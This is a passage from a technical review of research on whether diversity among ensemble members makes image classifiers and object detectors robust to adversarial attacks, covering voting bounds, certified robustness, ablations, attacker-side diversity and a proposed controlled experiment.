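With random selection, an image has only a probability of getting a wrong answer, so the measured success of an attack depends heavily on how the experimenter turns that probability into a verdict. Suppose the attacker has fooled some of ten members and one random member answers each query:

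| Members fooled | One new query is wrong | At least one of five is wrong | Most of eleven are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 41% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 83% | 8% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 99% | 75% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Which column to use depends on the application. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock may be able to try again, so one error in five attempts is enough. Someone uploading a banned picture to a filter that checks it once gets a single draw. A system that queries its own set eleven times and takes a vote is much harder to fool through a few weak members, but it has to compute eleven answers and is close to an ordinary ensemble.

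Many experiments stop at the first wrong answer. Qin and colleagues, for instance, count an attack as successful once the measured margin, which includes the defender's noise, drops below zero. This can make a defence look worse than it is, because an image with a 0.1% chance of a wrong answer per query will produce at least one error in 1,000 queries about 63% of the time, even if the attacker has made no progress.

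Stopping an attack early can also make a defence look better than it is, because the attack may have fooled only one weak member. This may have happened in Vo's tests. A fair test would estimate the error rate from new queries and continue the attack until that rate passes a preset level or the budget runs out. The queries used for these checks should count towards the budget, because a real attacker would have to make them too.

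The experimenter should apply the same rule to unmodified images. If one member in ten misclassifies a photograph, an attacker who can submit it five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

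## Whether diversity itself causes the robustness

Showing that diversity makes an ensemble robust requires comparing two ensembles that differ only in diversity, with strong attacks on both. Few experiments so far come close to this. The table lists what changed between each diverse ensemble and its baseline on CIFAR-10. Perturbation limits are in the $\ell_\infty$ norm unless marked otherwise.

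| Method | Members made to differ in | Members, diverse / baseline | Clean accuracy against baseline | Attacked images in training | Random selection | Accuracy under the hardest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Wrong-class scores | 3 / 3 | About equal | Neither | Neither | 0% at 0.01 |
| GAL | Gradients | 8 / 8 | 2 points lower | Neither | Neither | About 15% at 0.01 |
| DVERGE | Weaknesses | 8 / 8 | 3 points lower | Diverse set only | Neither | About 40% at 0.01 |
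| IG-BNN | Weights | 10 / 1 | 3 points higher | Both | Neither | 50%, baseline 31%, at 0.035 |
| Vo's SVGD set | Weights | 10 / 10 | 2 points lower | Neither | Both | 66%, baseline 52%, at $\ell_2$ 4.0, no averaging |
| Jasser and Garibay | First-layer weights | 10 / 10 | Equal | Neither | Both | 22%, baseline 15%, at 8/255, one member attacked at a time |

Of the three methods tested without separate adversarial training against strong attacks on the whole ensemble, DVERGE did best. It also had the lowest transfer between members, which fits the diversity explanation. But it was the only one of the three that trained on attacked images, so adversarial training explains its lead just as well.

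Jasser and Garibay made the best-controlled comparison. Their two sets had the same size and nearly the same clean accuracy, so the 7-point gain probably comes from pushing the weights apart. However, the gain is in resistance to attacks that transfer between members, not to an attack on all ten members, and it almost disappeared with adversarial training.

### Independent errors and a majority vote

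The theoretical case for diversity is an old argument about voting. If ensemble members make mistakes independently, a majority will rarely be wrong at the same time. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to adversarial examples. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. These models can rely on different features, so an attack on one may not work on another.

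Suppose an odd number $k$ of members vote, and an attack fools each with probability at most $p$, where $p$ is below one half. If their errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{majority fooled}) \leq \left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^k$$

The quantity in brackets is less than 1, so the bound shrinks exponentially as members join.

For a small ensemble, we can calculate the exact probability instead. If an attack fools each of five members with probability 0.3, the chance that it fools at least three is

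$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 = 0.163$$

The vote therefore cuts the error rate from 30% to about 16%. The bound gives 65% for this case, so it is very loose for five members.

If the attack fools each member with probability 0.7, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.837 that the vote is wrong. A single member, or a vote among five identical copies, would be wrong only 70% of the time. Independent errors improve a vote only when each member is right more than half the time. White-box attacks usually fool ordinary networks far more than half the time, so independent errors would hurt a voting ensemble of such networks.

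Hsu and colleagues also cover members whose errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two members' errors is at most $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{majority fooled}) \leq \frac{v}{v + \left(\frac{1}{2}-p\right)^2}, \qquad v = p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Adding members shrinks only the second part of $v$, so it no longer drives this bound to zero. With $p = 0.3$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the bound stays above 34% for any number of members, which is higher than a single member's 30% error rate. For this $p$, the bound guarantees an improvement over one member only if the correlation is below about 0.08.

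Errors can easily be more correlated than that, because some images are harder than others. Suppose an attack fools each member with probability 0.55 on half of the images and 0.05 on the other half. The average is still 0.3, and on any given image the five members fail independently. But the majority is wrong on 59.3% of the hard images and 0.1% of the easy ones, or 29.7% overall. The differences in image difficulty alone produce a correlation of 0.30, which removes almost all the benefit of voting.

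### The attacker chooses the perturbation

The theorems apply to any rule for perturbing images, so they technically cover an attacker who knows every member of the ensemble. But such an attacker will look for perturbations that violate the theorems' assumptions.

If any single perturbation fools each of the five members independently with probability 0.3, a random perturbation fools the majority 16.3% of the time. But an attacker who can try 20 unrelated perturbations on the same image has a 97% chance of finding at least one that fools the majority. Because the attacker keeps a perturbation that fools at least three members, the members' errors on it are no longer independent.

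More members make the search longer. With 25 members, a random perturbation fools the majority only 1.7% of the time, so the attacker needs about 200 tries for the same 97% chance. But a white-box attacker doesn't have to guess, because each gradient step moves towards perturbations that fool many members at once.

Hsu and colleagues' result for linear models makes it easy to see the difference between a transfer attack and a joint attack. If an $\ell_2$ attack of length $\eta$ targets one model, it lowers the margin of another model with weights $w$ by

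$$\eta\,\|w\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' weights. Take two models with weights of length 1 and an attack of length 1. At 60 degrees, an attack on the first model lowers the second's margin by 0.50. At 90 degrees it has no effect on the second at all. But an attacker who aims halfway between the two models lowers both margins by 0.87 at 60 degrees and by 0.71 at 90 degrees. Moving the models from 60 to 90 degrees apart removes all of the transfer and less than a fifth of the damage from the joint attack.

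Abdelnabi and Fritz's networks behaved in a similar way: a member resisted attacks on the others but not an attack that included it.

Hsu and colleagues reply that attacking many diverse models at once takes a lot of computation and that a perturbation that fools them all may not exist. They also report that switching models remained feasible under such attacks on decision trees. Their point about computation is reasonable for trees, which have no useful gradient. It is much weaker for neural networks, where each extra member adds one forward and backward pass to each step of the attack.

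Their main experiments used six tabular datasets about people, including loan and criminal-justice records. On each dataset, they attacked only the best tree and tested the other trees in the Rashomon set on the same attacked inputs. Trees that had disagreed more with the best tree on ordinary data tended to be more accurate under the attack, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the six datasets.

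Part of this correlation arises because there are only two labels. If the best tree is wrong on every attacked input, any tree that disagrees with it there must be right. With ten classes, two members can disagree and both be wrong. Hsu and colleagues measured disagreement on ordinary inputs, so the correlation doesn't follow entirely from having two labels, but it is weak evidence about image classifiers.

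Another test scored each group of trees by the accuracy of its best tree under attack. Bigger groups tend to score higher even if they are no more diverse, because they have more trees to choose from. To get that accuracy, a defender would also have to find out which tree is best.

### Guarantees for ensembles

A certified result avoids the question of whether the attack was strong enough. It proves that no perturbation within a limit changes the answer.

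Basic calculus shows how margins and gradients affect such a guarantee. Take an ensemble that averages its members' scores, and let $\bar{m}(x)$ be the lead of the right class over one rival class. If this lead is $\beta$-smooth, the condition that TRS places on each member's loss, then no perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $r$ or less can give the rival the lead as long as

$$\bar{m}(x) > r\,\|\nabla\bar{m}(x)\|_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta r^2$$

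A large margin helps directly. Diverse gradients help because they partly cancel when averaged, which shortens $\nabla\bar{m}$. Suppose two members each have a lead of 0.5 and a gradient of length 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the guaranteed radius is 0.45 if their gradients are parallel and 0.59 if they are perpendicular, a gain of 30%. If the networks are less smooth, with $\beta = 8$, the radii are 0.25 and 0.28, a gain of only 10%.

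Ordinary ReLU networks don't meet the smoothness condition, so the usual certificates come from randomised smoothing. The program adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, apply this to an ensemble. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the ensemble gives the top class with probability at least $P_A$ under that noise, the answer can't change within an $\ell_2$ radius of

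$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(P_A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.64 if $P_A$ is 0.90 and 1.16 if it is 0.99. If the program can't establish that $P_A$ is above one half, it gives no answer.

This certificate treats the ensemble as one classifier and sets no conditions on the members' margins, gradients or diversity. Diversity matters only if it raises $P_A$, which it can do by averaging out the effect of the noise. As a simple model, suppose that under noise each member's margin is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. One network is then right 84% of the time and gets a radius of $\sigma$. Averaging five members with independent margins raises the radius to $2.24\sigma$, but only to $1.09\sigma$ if their margins have a correlation of 0.8.

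Independence is a much safer assumption here than in the voting argument, because the defender draws the noise and the certificate already allows for the worst shift an attacker could make to the image.

Sadig and colleagues trained five networks with different noise levels, each between 0.5 and 1.5 times a base level, and softened the training labels by a different amount for each network. They compared this ensemble with a single smoothed network, an earlier weighted ensemble called SWEEN, and a version of CEAR without the varied noise.

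On CIFAR-10, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 37% for one network, 46% for SWEEN, 47% for CEAR without varied noise and 49% for full CEAR. Simply using an ensemble accounted for 9 of the 12 points that full CEAR gained over one network. With $\sigma = 1$ and a radius of 1.5, the accuracies were 6%, 9%, 8% and 15%, so most of the gain came from varying the noise.

This benefit may not come from diversity, because varying the noise also changes the members individually. Some train with more noise than the base level, which could improve accuracy at large radii by itself. The benefit also depended on the voting rule. These results use a vote weighted by each member's certified accuracy. With the other rule in the paper, a geometric median, varying the noise at $\sigma = 0.5$ lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every radius where the ensemble had any. A fairer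 test would compare CEAR with five networks that all train at the best single noise level.

Sadig and colleagues credit an earlier paper, *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022), with improving robustness by combining diverse predictions, but add that the certified accuracy of such ensembles still drops steeply at larger radii. CEAR's certified accuracy also drops steeply, to at best 25% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.

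### Changing the diversity or the training

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing diversity directly. It protects a self-driving car's camera against printed patches that make it miss a stop sign. A generator network turns random noise into small corrections to a pretrained object detector, so the car can use ten new detectors for every frame.

The ablation switches two kinds of diversity on and off. For weight diversity, a penalty lowers the correlation between the detectors' weights. For what Wu and colleagues call functional diversity, each detector is trained on images whose pixels are shuffled within small blocks, with a different pattern for each detector. Functional diversity therefore changes each detector's input as well as what it computes. Average precision is a standard accuracy score for detectors, from 0 to 1.

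| | Attack success | Average precision, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary detector | 72.8% | 0.562 |
| Ten detectors, no added diversity | 70.5% | 0.562 |
| Ten, weight diversity | 61.3% | 0.544 |
| Ten, different shuffling | 49.8% | 0.476 |
| Ten, both | 19.5% | 0.424 |

Ten detectors without added diversity did barely better than one, so neither ensemble size nor random generation explains the result. The two kinds of diversity together lowered attack success by 51 points, while their separate effects add up to only 30. Shuffling the images for an ordinary detector without retraining it raised attack success to 83.4%, so shuffling isn't a defence by itself. This is some of the best evidence that diversity can cause robustness.

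This result doesn't carry over easily to image classifiers. In this test, the car keeps any object that any of the ten detectors reports, so the attacker has to fool all ten. A classifier can't use this rule because it has to settle on one label. If an attack fools each of five members independently with probability 0.7, it fools all five only 17% of the time but a majority 84% of the time. Keeping every detection also lets in false ones, and average precision fell from 0.562 to 0.424. Wu and colleagues recover most of this loss with a more careful rule that treats disagreement between the detectors as a sign of attack.

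The attacker also didn't know the random noise that set the weights and shuffling patterns, so some of the protection may come from secrecy. The ablation covers only one type of attack.

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) varied ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They trained single ResNet-18s and ensembles on CIFAR-10. The members of an ensemble trained either on the same data or on separate shares of it. All models were then tested with perturbations limited to 8/255. The transfer attack used ten substitute networks with various architectures, and Square Attack had 500 queries per image.

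| | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Transfer attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Seven, same data | 0.1 | 96% | 0% | 40% |
| Seven, separate data | 0.1 | 86% | 63% | 41% |
| One network | 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Seven, same data | 0.0001 | 87% | 52% | 28% |

Lowering the learning rate raised a single network's accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 48%, while seven members with the same data and the usual learning rate stayed at 0%. A single network has no ensemble diversity, so any study that reports better transfer robustness has to rule out this kind of training change as the cause.

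The lower learning rate also cut accuracy under Square Attack from 26% to 13%. Zimmer and Karame attribute both effects to smoothness. A less smooth network has gradients that differ more from those of the attacker's smooth substitutes, which hinders transfer. But a smaller perturbation also tends to be enough to fool the network, which helps an attacker who queries it directly.

Training on separate data is the best case for diversity here. Accuracy under the transfer attack rose from 7% with three members to 63% with seven, which Zimmer and Karame attribute largely to greater diversity. However, each of the seven members also had less than half as much data as each of the three, and clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. Testing a single network trained on one seventh of the data would show how much of the gain comes from the smaller training set, but their table doesn't include one.

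The substitutes also all used default training settings. An attacker who trained substitutes with the same low learning rate or on similarly small datasets might do much better, as happened when Yang and colleagues used DVERGE substitutes against DVERGE.

Adversarial training was more robust than all of these ensembles. Its accuracy was about 86% on clean inputs, 69% under the transfer attack and 68% under Square Attack, based on the differences Zimmer and Karame report between it and their tuned models. Their best tuned ensemble with evenly divided data reached 87%, 62% and 44%. Adversarial training takes much longer and loses about one point of clean accuracy, but it gains about 24 points under Square Attack. All of the Square Attack results probably overstate robustness because the attack used only 500 queries.

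### Diversity on the attacker's side

Attackers can use diverse models too. In *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, Tang, Wang and colleagues attack several substitute networks and then use the resulting image on an unknown target. Their attack, SMER, keeps the differences between the substitutes' gradients, which some earlier attacks try to reduce. It takes a step against one substitute at a time, in random order, and adjusts how much weight each substitute gets.

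SMER was tested on ImageNet-style images with four convolutional substitute models. With momentum added to the attack, it succeeded against three adversarially trained targets 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 44.0% for simply combining the substitutes' scores.

This comparison does not fully support the title's claim, because every attack used the same four substitutes. Tang and colleagues changed how the attack uses the differences between the substitutes, not how different they are. The two attacks that reduce these differences also gave conflicting results, with one reaching 54.2%, better than simple combination, and the other only 37.0%. SMER's reweighting and extra inner steps could account for some of its lead. Hsu and colleagues do cite a more direct result by Yao and colleagues (2025), that diversity among substitutes makes attacks transfer better.

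This means diverse members help a defender only while they stay secret. An attacker who obtains several of them can use them as diverse substitutes for attacking the rest. SMER steps against one model at a time, so it also suits attacks on defenses that select a model at random.

Diverse members can also leak more of the training data. Hsu and colleagues tried to reconstruct 100 training records from up to 200 decision trees, and the reconstruction was more accurate when the released trees differed widely than when they were similar. A defence that shows outsiders each member's answers separately could carry the same risk, although none of these studies tested that on image classifiers.

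### An experiment that would isolate diversity

A direct test could train ensembles of ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, varying only the strength of the repulsion between members. The repulsive deep ensemble update suits this test better than standard SVGD because it doesn't mix the members' gradients. At zero strength, it is the same as ordinary deep ensemble training. The test could also include three positive strengths and one negative strength, which pulls the members together. If diversity causes robustness, the negative setting should make the ensemble less robust.

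Each repulsion strength would need versions with and without adversarial training, and about five training runs of each to measure chance variation. That makes 50 sets, or 500 networks. Testing both averaged predictions and random selection of a network would need no extra training, because both can use the same sets. Running the experiment separately with repulsion between weights, between predictions and between gradients would show which kind of diversity matters, but would take three times as much training.

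Member accuracy is the hardest thing to keep equal because strong repulsion usually lowers it. Stopping the control networks early would equalize accuracy, but Zimmer and Karame's results suggest that changes in training can affect robustness by themselves. It would be better to report two controls, one with equal training and one with equal member accuracy, and to trust only a gain over both. All the ensembles should get the same total computation, including the time spent on repulsion. Comparing them with a single large network trained on the same budget would show whether an ensemble is worth using.

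The attacks should use the same images for every set and count an image as a failure if any attack succeeds. At a minimum, they should include:

- White-box attacks on all ten members together, including MORA for averaged outputs and ARC for random selection.
- Transfer attacks from substitutes trained with the same repulsion.
- Square Attack with repeated queries averaged, and a decision-based attack, both with budgets from 1,000 to at least 100,000 queries per image.

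With 1,000 images, the largest budget allows up to 100 million queries per set for each attack. The sampling error in the difference between two sets would be about 2 points, or less if the analysis compares the sets image by image. Random selection would also need a success rule fixed in advance.

The results across query budgets would be the most informative. If stronger repulsion helps at 1,000 queries but the advantage disappears by 100,000, diversity only makes adversarial examples slower to find. If the advantage appears under transfer attacks but not under joint white-box attacks, the members have different weaknesses that one perturbation can still exploit together. The results would show that diversity causes real robustness only if accuracy under the strongest attack rose with repulsion while member accuracy stayed the same. This would matter most if it also held for the adversarially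 trained sets, since those are the ones a defender would want to use.
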